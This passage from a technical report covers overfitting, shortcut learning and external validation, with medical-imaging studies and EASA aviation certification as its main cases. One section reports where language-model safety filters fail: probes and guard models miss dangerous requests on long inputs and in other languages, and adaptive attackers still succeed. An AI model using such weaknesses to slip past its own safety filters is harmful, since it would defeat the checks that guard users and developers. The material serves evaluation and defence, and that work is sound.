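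Higher accuracy also doesn't reliably mean that a model is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as an animal that belongs to none of its classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet models and found that this ability improved with accuracy up to about 76%, then declined slightly. A more accurate model may therefore need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs just as much as the model it replaces.

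### Robust training compared with plain training

On these tests, methods meant to produce robust models have rarely done better than plain training. Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network, one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its inputs, on their new and slightly harder CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend for ordinary networks predicted, so the training gave it no extra protection against the harder pictures. Koh and colleagues likewise found that existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the performance gap between old and new conditions on WILDS.

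The usual remedies for overfitting help only as much as they improve ordinary accuracy. When Miller and colleagues varied regularisation, model size, training time and the amount of training data, the models moved along the existing line without rising above it. Pretraining on a larger and more varied dataset sometimes did more, putting models on a different line for the wildlife cameras but not for the satellite pictures. On Camelyon17, strong data augmentation made accuracy at the new hospital much less variable, though large differences remained.

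Training on the worst group's loss, described earlier, needs labelled examples from each group, and the new hospital in Camelyon17 supplied none for training.

Developers who test a robustness method should therefore compare a model trained with it to a plainly trained model that has the same accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose a new method raises a detector's accuracy from 80% to 84% in fog and from 92% to 95% in clear weather. If plainly trained detectors with 95% accuracy in clear weather also score 84% in fog, the method has improved the detector but has not made it more robust than its clear-weather accuracy would predict.

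## External validation of medical models and language-model safety filters

External validation tests a finished model on data from another place, time or population. It is harder to pass than an ordinary held-out test because held-out data usually share the training data's equipment, record-keeping and mix of people. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for assessing medical AI, warns that diagnostic models can learn a hospital's scanner settings, coding habits and documentation practices.

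Models often fail external validation because of shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the label in data from the training source but not elsewhere. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The pedestrian detector that relied on sharp shadows is an example. A shortcut recurs in held-out data from the same source, unlike the quirks an overfitted model memorises, so it raises the test score.

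### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. They trained models on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital, or from both. They used X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana only for testing. The scores are AUCs, which measure how often a model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

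| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The external score was lower in all five comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in three. The other two were both tests in Indiana, where only 39 of 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so a substantial drop could easily go undetected.

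The model scored 0.931 on the combined X-rays, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when Zech and colleagues tested each hospital separately. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%), not because the model had more training data. In about three-quarters of the pairs that make up the combined AUC, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH, so a model could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

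A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the picture.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in each group. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are uncertain because it had so few pneumonia cases, but the gap between internal and external scores in the second comparison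 was far too large to be chance.

A fall in AUC can mean many false alarms. To catch 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the model trained on both hospitals had to flag about 2,900 of the 3,768 other X-rays. Even this result depended on using the Indiana diagnoses to set the alarm threshold, and a hospital could do the same only if it had labelled X-rays of its own.

A model built for a single hospital can still learn to predict disease from where in the hospital an X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only after looking through the images.

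### How researchers found the COVID-19 shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained X-ray models on positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. Any difference between the two collections could then perfectly separate positive from negative cases. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such models using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and other online sources, and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH.

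According to the study's 2020 preprint, the models had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from these collections and 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region. These models had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish X-rays and 0.70 on the first collections. The first set of models lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more than half.

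Simpler models had just as large a gap, so the size of the network was not the cause. The two collections also defined a positive case differently, which could have contributed to the gap because a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as hoped, but it also often added or removed markers.

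DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays to check whether the models were using the cues these methods suggested. In one example, moving the marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually produced a much smaller change. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the estimate, because shoulders tended to appear there in the positive X-rays.

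They also warned that a model can pass an external test by using a shortcut that works in both the original and the new data. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both datasets, a model could use sex to raise both scores. Visible signs of treatment can also become shortcuts. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) cites a public dataset in which 80% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, the usual treatment. A model that detects the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

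Most proposed remedies concern the data. In a Physics World interview, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021), DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek said better data had helped considerably, while changing the network's design had made little difference.

Developers can also check a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one medically irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.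 The method can find only the kinds of shortcut its networks were built to detect.

Shortcuts were one of several problems in this research. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), Roberts and colleagues searched for studies of models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies and examined the 61 that passed their quality screening. None of the models had potential clinical use, because all had flawed methods, underlying biases or both.

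### How often medical models face an external test

Public records of approved devices often don't contain enough information to judge how widely a model will work. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed by the end of August 2024. The public summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%), and did not address the question for 180. Only 41 of the 505 studies were described as prospective and only 12 as randomised, while about half of the summaries gave no study design. A clinical study can use patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, so these figures don't show how many devices passed an external test.

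Three reviews found external validation in fewer than 30% of the medical-model studies they covered. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (2026) found it in 11 of 47 diabetes studies. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026) found it in 11 of 40 fracture-diagnosis studies, and only one of the 40 followed new patients forward in time. For abdominal radiology, *From promise to practice* (2025) found it in fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies.

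Scores usually fall in external tests, but by very different amounts. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports that AUCs often fell by about 0.05 to 0.1. The score of a model for predicting bleeding during surgery fell from 0.85 to 0.80 in its developers' external test. When another team tested it across several countries, it scored only 0.63, according to *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (2026). One external test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in places that differ more from where it was built.

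How well a model performs on external data may also depend on the type of data it uses. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), one brain-scan model had an accuracy of 96.4% internally and 98.2% at another hospital. A speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers. Handwriting models fell from about 82% balanced accuracy, which gives patients and healthy people equal weight, to between 38% and 65% when tested on a language they had not been trained on.

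When medical models do worse on outside data, they often raise more false alarms. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six models, all of which did at least slightly worse on outside data. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears. For example, specificity fell sharply when researchers applied a fracture model trained on younger patients to older ones.

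Some models do better on outside data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026) describes an eye-tumour model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 on outside data, possibly because the two groups of patients differed in how often their condition became cancerous. Zech and colleagues noted that an external test can also be easier if a doctor has picked clear examples and labelled them carefully. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.87 in external tests and 0.83 in internal ones, but only six of the 30 studies included both kinds of test, so the averages mostly compare different models.

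### Safety filters on unfamiliar requests

Developers of language models use filters to screen for dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. One kind of filter is a guard model, a separate, often small, language model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. Another is a probe, which takes less compute. It is a very small classifier that uses the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a request. A filter can miss a dangerous request and let it through, or raise a false alarm that can block a legitimate user.

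Safety filters can be almost perfectly accurate on familiar data but perform badly on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The probes had apparently learned superficial patterns rather than what makes a request harmful. Guard models can have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports one that was 85.3% accurate on a full test set but 33.8% accurate on the test prompts that did not come from public datasets. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to public benchmarks or that benchmark prompts had leaked into its training data.

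### Other languages

A guard model trained mostly on English may do much worse in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English. It calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" that does not carry over to languages with little training data.

*SingGuard* (2026) tested Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 on two multilingual sets of requests. At least 95% of its alarms were correct on both sets, but it missed 42% of the unsafe requests in one and 71% in the other. The published scores imply that it raised false alarms on only about 2% and 4% of the safe requests, so a team that looked only at false alarms would have thought the filter was working well.

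Training on more languages seems to help. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for English and ten Indian languages. On users' requests, its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other languages. This was the developers' own evaluation, so it doesn't show how the model would do on requests others collected.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used an outside benchmark as well as its own multilingual test, and its smallest model got an F1 score of 86.1 (out of 100) on both. The two tests used different English prompts and translation methods, so the agreement is encouraging. But both consist of prompts translated from English, and people writing in their own language may phrase requests differently or use slang that a translator would not.

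### Longer inputs and the Gemini probes

The most detailed of these studies is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones took a lot of compute, then tested them on inputs that were often close to a million tokens long.

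The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the probe's weights and n is the number of tokens. The probe raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. In a very long input, the relevant tokens are a tiny share of the total, so they hardly affect the average. The researchers therefore tried a probe that calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average.

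The table compares these two probes with three other filters. "Security questions" are harmless questions that resemble requests for an attack.

| Filter | False alarms: short ordinary requests | False alarms: security questions | False alarms: long ordinary requests | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
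| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Highest single tokens | 1.9% | 17.4% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Developers could not have predicted from the averaging probe's results on short inputs that it would miss nearly all the long attacks. The probe hardly ever flagged a long input, so even its false-alarm rate on long inputs looked reassuring, at 0.5%.

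Scoring requests by their highest-scoring individual tokens, by contrast, caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long requests, because a longer request contains more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a harmless 100-token request would set it off about once in 1,000 times, and a harmless 900,000-token request would almost always set it off.

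Training on long inputs also solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The ten-token design did nearly as well without any long training examples. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a filter needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across many kinds of input.

The probe's design affected test error more than the random seed used in training. Choosing the best of 100 copies trained from different seeds typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the averaging probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. This error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as misses. The seed that did best on the validation data was often far from the best on the test data, possibly because the validation data contained only short inputs.

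When dangerous requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms for each correct one. If 100 of a million short requests were dangerous, the ten-token probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 78 would be correct. One remedy is for the probe to decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a full language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either filter alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers report that a combination of probe and Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

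Google has used these findings in filters for public versions of Gemini. The results cover only cyberattack requests, and the methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

### Would a better split have caught these faults?

In the pneumonia study, a better split of the data would have revealed the problem. Developers who trained a model on both hospitals could have scored it on each hospital separately, which would have given 0.805 and 0.733 instead of 0.931. They could also have trained on one hospital and tested on the other. TRIAGE recommends reporting results for each site for this reason.

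No way of splitting the first COVID-19 dataset into training and test sets could have fixed its flaws. DeGrave and colleagues kept all of each patient's X-rays in the same part, which prevents data leakage but leaves the markers in the images. Holding out a whole collection would have produced a test set with only positive or only negative cases, so the developers could not have measured how well the model told them apart. They needed X-rays of both healthy and sick patients from the same hospitals.

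In a third case, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set that ran until January 2022. Splitting the first set by date and testing on its latest patients might have revealed part of this drop. But the two sets' date ranges overlapped by almost a year, so the passage of time may not be the only explanation.

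The same reasoning applies to filters. A team whose data include several languages or prompt collections can hold out one at a time for testing. The large performance drops in *False Sense of Security* suggest that this would expose many weak probes. But a team with only short English prompts cannot test a filter on long inputs or other languages by splitting its data differently. It needs new prompts, such as those Kramár and colleagues made by combining short requests with large amounts of computer code.

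New test data are usually easier to get for a filter than for a medical model. A filter team can write or generate thousands of prompts, whereas testing a medical model requires a hospital to share patient records and someone to confirm the diagnoses. But generated prompts may have regularities that real requests lack, and a filter can learn those as shortcuts too. Users can also change how they write in response to a filter, a problem that pneumonia models do not have.

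Before training, developers in either field can list how the conditions of use will differ from their data, such as in hospital, scanner, language or length of input. If the data already vary in one of these ways, developers can use it to separate the training and test sets. Otherwise, they need to collect data that vary in that way. These tests still won't expose a cue that is present everywhere, such as the chest tube, so someone with medical knowledge also has to check what the model is relying on.

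## Safety standards and worked safety cases

An aviation authority has to accept the evidence for a trained model before an airline can fly with it in a safety function. For conventional software, much of that evidence concerns how engineers built the program. They write requirements, trace each function to a requirement and test that the software meets it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says that machine learning raises technical questions these methods don't cover. An engineer can trace "warn if the landing gear is up" to lines of code, but no particular weights in a network correspond to "recognise a runway".

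Rule-makers have mostly responded with process standards, which set out what developers should do and record at each stage, from collecting data to installing the finished model. EASA's 2024 concept paper is a detailed example.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the system's requirements to the detailed design, then up through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. For machine learning, EASA extends the V to a W. The first descent covers requirements, data and training, and the first ascent covers tests of the trained model. In the second half of the W, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there.

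The paper divides this work into numbered objectives. The ones below bear most directly on overfitting and weak robustness.

| Objective | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Sets acceptable levels of bias, variance, stability and robustness in advance |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Gives a numerical generalisation bound and checks it with the test set |
| LM-07 and LM-08 | Estimates the bias and variance of the type of model and of the chosen model |
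| LM-11 | Analyses how much the result of training changes if the data or settings change a little |
| LM-12 | Checks that ordinary input noise does not upset the model anywhere in its operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Tests the model in adverse conditions, outside its domain and on adversarial inputs |

LM-02 comes before training because a team under pressure can easily decide that a detector's miss rate is acceptable once they have seen it. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in fog, the team will find that harder to accept when the plan already sets a limit of 3%.

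The objectives are guidance rather than law, and EASA states that following them does not guarantee approval. How many of them apply depends on the risk. EASA limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, to components of low criticality, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for it.

### A bound that large networks cannot meet

LM-04 is the most demanding of these objectives. EASA offers a bound based on the VC dimension V as an example:

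gap < √( (V ln(2n/V) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Suppose V equals the number of weights, which is optimistic for most networks, and δ is 5%. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights, the bound is 26 percentage points with a million examples and 3.5 points with 100 million. For an image network with 25 million weights, the bound is still 72 points with 100 million labelled pictures.

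EASA acknowledges in its paper that bounds for large models are often too large unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, developers may use bounds that are calculated from a large test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. The 10,000 test pictures discussed earlier gave a margin of 1.4 points for a network of any size.

This makes LM-04 achievable, but it weakens LM-14. A bound calculated from the training data is a prediction that an untouched test set can show to be wrong. If developers calculate the bound from the test set, they can't use the same set to check it independently and would need a second one.

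Keeping even one test set valid is difficult. EASA warns that if developers correct the data or change the training settings after a poor test result, the test set may no longer be valid and they may have to collect another. A project that does this four times could therefore need five test sets.

### Bias, variance and repeatable training

For LM-07, EASA recommends choosing a model type complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance is high. Developers can estimate bias and variance by cross-validation or by retraining on random resamples of the data. They may choose a simpler model with somewhat higher bias if it still meets the performance targets, because it may generalise better and is usually easier to explain.

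The measure proposed for LM-08 is less convincing. EASA defines bias there as the mean of the error on the training data, and variance as the statistical variance of that error. A fully connected network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified every training picture correctly but only 51% of the test pictures. If it fits its training set perfectly every time, its bias and variance are both zero, so a network that has memorised its data is ideal by this measure.

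Other objectives would reveal that network's overfitting, since LM-07 uses validation data and LM-09 requires an evaluation on the test set. But a developer who reported only the LM-08 figures would have no evidence about overfitting. The spread of errors on held-out data across models trained on different samples would be more informative.

LM-11 deals with repeatability. Developers should examine what happens if they replace some training examples, add noise, introduce labelling errors or start from different random weights. This could reveal the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, provided they compare the retrained copies under difficult conditions.

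Many developers start from a network that someone else trained. EASA allows them to rely on the supplier's documents for several objectives, including those on the generalisation bound and training stability. If the documents are inadequate, the developers must produce the evidence themselves, which may be impossible without the original training data. If they retrain the network for a new task, the training objectives apply to the new model.

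### Robustness and the limits of the domain

For LM-13, EASA lists snow and fog as examples of adverse conditions for a camera. It also asks for tests with inputs from outside the domain and with adversarial cases that do not come from any written requirement. It considers formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations, such as the region around a single image.

EASA suggests that developers could use optimisation tools to find adversarial inputs, add them to the training data and retrain. Doing this once is much weaker than adversarial training, which repeats the search at every training step. After a single round, the network may resist the inputs the tool found but still fail on others close to them.

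Developers also have to evaluate the model across all pairs of domain parameters. A domain with ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, has 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations to cover, compared with almost ten million combinations of all ten parameters. Covering pairs is practical, but a small test set could include every pair and still have no picture of a dark coat in the rain at night.

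The number of pictures per combination also matters. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% takes 300 independent pictures without an error. If the pictures were ideally arranged, 7,500 would supply 300 for every pair of ranges. Each combination of three ranges would appear about 60 times, so testers would easily notice a detector that missed everyone in one of them.

All of this depends on which parameters the engineers include in the domain. If they list the light level but not cloud, they could meet the coverage requirement with pictures taken in bright and dim sunshine, and approve the detector that relies on shadows. EASA requires them to reassess the domain after testing, which gives someone who knows the subject another chance to notice the omission.

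### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is the first part of a two-stage proposal, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the notice covers systems built with supervised or unsupervised learning that assist people or work in a team with them.

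A second proposal would apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. The regulations EASA lists for this cover subjects including air taxis, aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period for the first notice had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The new specifications were therefore still a proposal.

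Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Reinforcement learning may need different evidence because a system that learns by trial and error generates much of its own training data, so developers cannot simply divide a fixed dataset into training, validation and test sets.

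In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they had verified that a model generalises and is robust. It also argued that the effort should match the risk and how far people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's results, the tool may need no formal qualification.

### Standards outside EASA

EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EASA was already following that work when it wrote the 2024 paper, because industry standards can give developers an accepted way to meet a regulator's objectives.

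ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety in general, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. The second class needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, to achieve the required properties. No known set of methods is enough for the third. A small network with a few measured inputs might belong in the second class, while a large one that interprets street scenes could belong in the third. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information rather than requirements. ISO and IEC planned a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed it.

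ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Overfitting and weak robustness fit well under ISO 21448, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be running exactly as designed.

The EU's AI Act is law, but its technical requirements are general. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article sets no maximum error rate. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through the aviation rules that EASA is preparing.

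| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules; comments closed March 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 as a technical report |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 as a specification |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties for high-risk systems postponed |

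An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

### Trying the objectives on real systems

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which methods could meet its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the full report, though its conclusions are the contractors' and do not bind the agency. The paper *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, summarises the results for three aviation systems.

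The first converts air traffic controllers' spoken instructions into text and is meant to get no more than 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, background noise or speed of speech. The second looks for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third is ACAS Xu, where the aim was a network that fits the system's lookup tables completely.

These targets illustrate one of the project's main criticisms, that technical scores often do not show whether a system meets its operational needs. If one word in ten is wrong, and errors are independent, only 28% of 12-word instructions will be entirely correct. Some errors are harmless, but a wrong digit in an altitude is not. Belkacem and colleagues raise the same concern about 95% accuracy, because its meaning for safety depends on which 5% of outputs are wrong.

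The researchers tried several generalisation bounds, first on very small models and datasets and then on the aviation systems. The results varied with network design. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gave the researchers more confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The VC calculation above shows one reason for this difference. The researchers also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights fall as the generalisation gap rises, as Jiang and colleagues found for the spectral bound.

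ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because its lookup table already contains the desired answers. Developers can compare the network with the table at every entry instead of estimating its error from a sample. No such table exists for damaged aircraft or spoken instructions. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing system, allowing all their test data to come from that system. Checking every entry does not test the inputs between entries, so proofs are useful there.

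Two attempts to correct the imbalance between common and rare cases in the ACAS Xu data did not clearly improve generalisation, though they may have helped stability and robustness. The researchers also looked for ways to tell whether a dataset is complete and representative, and identified more than 15 factors that affect this. No tool they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and experts still had to interpret the results.

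For robustness, the project rated the three kinds of method that ISO/IEC 24029 also distinguishes. The table shows some of the ratings.

| What engineers want to check | Empirical methods, such as field trials | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of training | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
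| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | In combination with statistical methods |
| Which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |

The ratings are the researchers' prior assessment, not measured results. Because empirical methods provide less confidence, the researchers would consider relying on them for low-criticality applications. That seems reasonable for estimating a property such as variance. A field trial can still reveal a problem, such as mud on a lens, that nobody included in the test data or the formal property. The project recommends combining methods.

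### Checking the model after conversion

The neural network that runs on an aircraft usually differs from the one that passed its tests on a development computer. Engineers convert the tested network to another file format, remove parts needed only for training and may store its weights with fewer digits. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based landing guidance, examined this problem in CoDANN, two joint reports on design assurance for neural networks. The second report covers the step from trained model to target hardware.

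Small changes in the weights can change an answer near a decision boundary. Suppose a detector reports an obstacle when its score exceeds 0.500. If the trained model scores an image 0.503 and the converted model scores it 0.498, the converted model will not report the obstacle.

A model can keep the same accuracy score after conversion but make different errors. For example, a detector might miss 200 of 10,000 obstacles both before and after conversion, but with 40 of the original misses corrected and 40 new ones introduced. If the new misses are all at night in rain, the converted model is more dangerous in those conditions. Engineers therefore need to compare the two models' results on each image as well as their total error.

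EASA requires developers to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model and to show that conversion has preserved the properties they established earlier. It expects them to need specific verification methods for this, such as formal methods. A proof about the original weights doesn't automatically apply to the rounded ones. If rounding or removing weights could change the model's behaviour, EASA wants developers to treat these changes as part of training, so that they verify the effects before installation.

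Hardware can introduce further differences. Mathematical libraries may add numbers in a different order, and EASA notes that the timing of operations on graphics processors can vary from run to run. A correct answer can also arrive too late. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres a second travels 14 metres during a 0.2-second delay. The final tests therefore use the actual computer, first alone and then connected to the real sensors or a representative version of the surrounding system.

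### From an aircraft target to a miss rate per image

Aviation safety targets are set for an aircraft, but a detector's performance is usually measured per image. European guidance for large aeroplanes limits a failure with hazardous effects to about one in ten million flight hours, and one with catastrophic effects to about one in a billion. Engineers have to translate such a limit into a requirement for the network.

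Consider an invented system that watches for obstacles on the runway during landing, where missing one would be hazardous.

1. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per two-hour flight.
2. If one landing in 10,000 has an obstacle on the runway, the system may miss it on 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.002 of those approaches, or one in 500.
3. The camera takes ten useful images on each approach, and a detection in any one of them alerts the pilot. If misses are independent, the permitted miss rate p for each image satisfies p¹⁰ = 0.002, so p = 0.54.

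By this calculation, a detector that misses more than half of all obstacles in individual images would be good enough. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent between images, which is implausible for ten pictures of the same object in the same light. The next table shows what happens if some approaches to an obstacle are so difficult that the detector misses it in every image.

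| Miss rate per image | How the misses occur | Obstacles missed on the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | Independently | 0.2%, the limit |
| 5% | Independently | About one in ten trillion |
| 5% | One-tenth come from approaches where every image fails | 0.5% |
| 5% | All come from approaches where every image fails | 5% |

In the third row, the detector's error rate per image is less than a tenth of the permitted 54%, yet it misses two and a half times as many obstacles as the target allows. If misses always occur together, the permitted error rate per image is 0.2% instead of 54%.

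Engineers can test the assumption by measuring how often a miss in one image is followed by a miss in the next. In the third row, this would happen about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if misses were independent. Counting whole approaches is safer because it doesn't rely on the assumption. By the rule of three, 1,500 independent approaches with an obstacle and no failure to alert would support the limit of one in 500. That is far less testing than the 30 million flight hours needed to demonstrate the original target directly.

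The lower reliability requirement depends on the assumption that only one landing in 10,000 has an obstacle. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the system needs to be ten times as reliable. The alert rule also produces false alerts. If each image of an empty runway has an independent 0.1% chance of a false detection, about one landing in 100 will have a false alert, or roughly 100 false alerts for every real obstacle.

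### A worked case for pedestrian braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system. They released the system and its safety case as open source, so other researchers can examine the full argument. The car and its surroundings exist only in a simulator.

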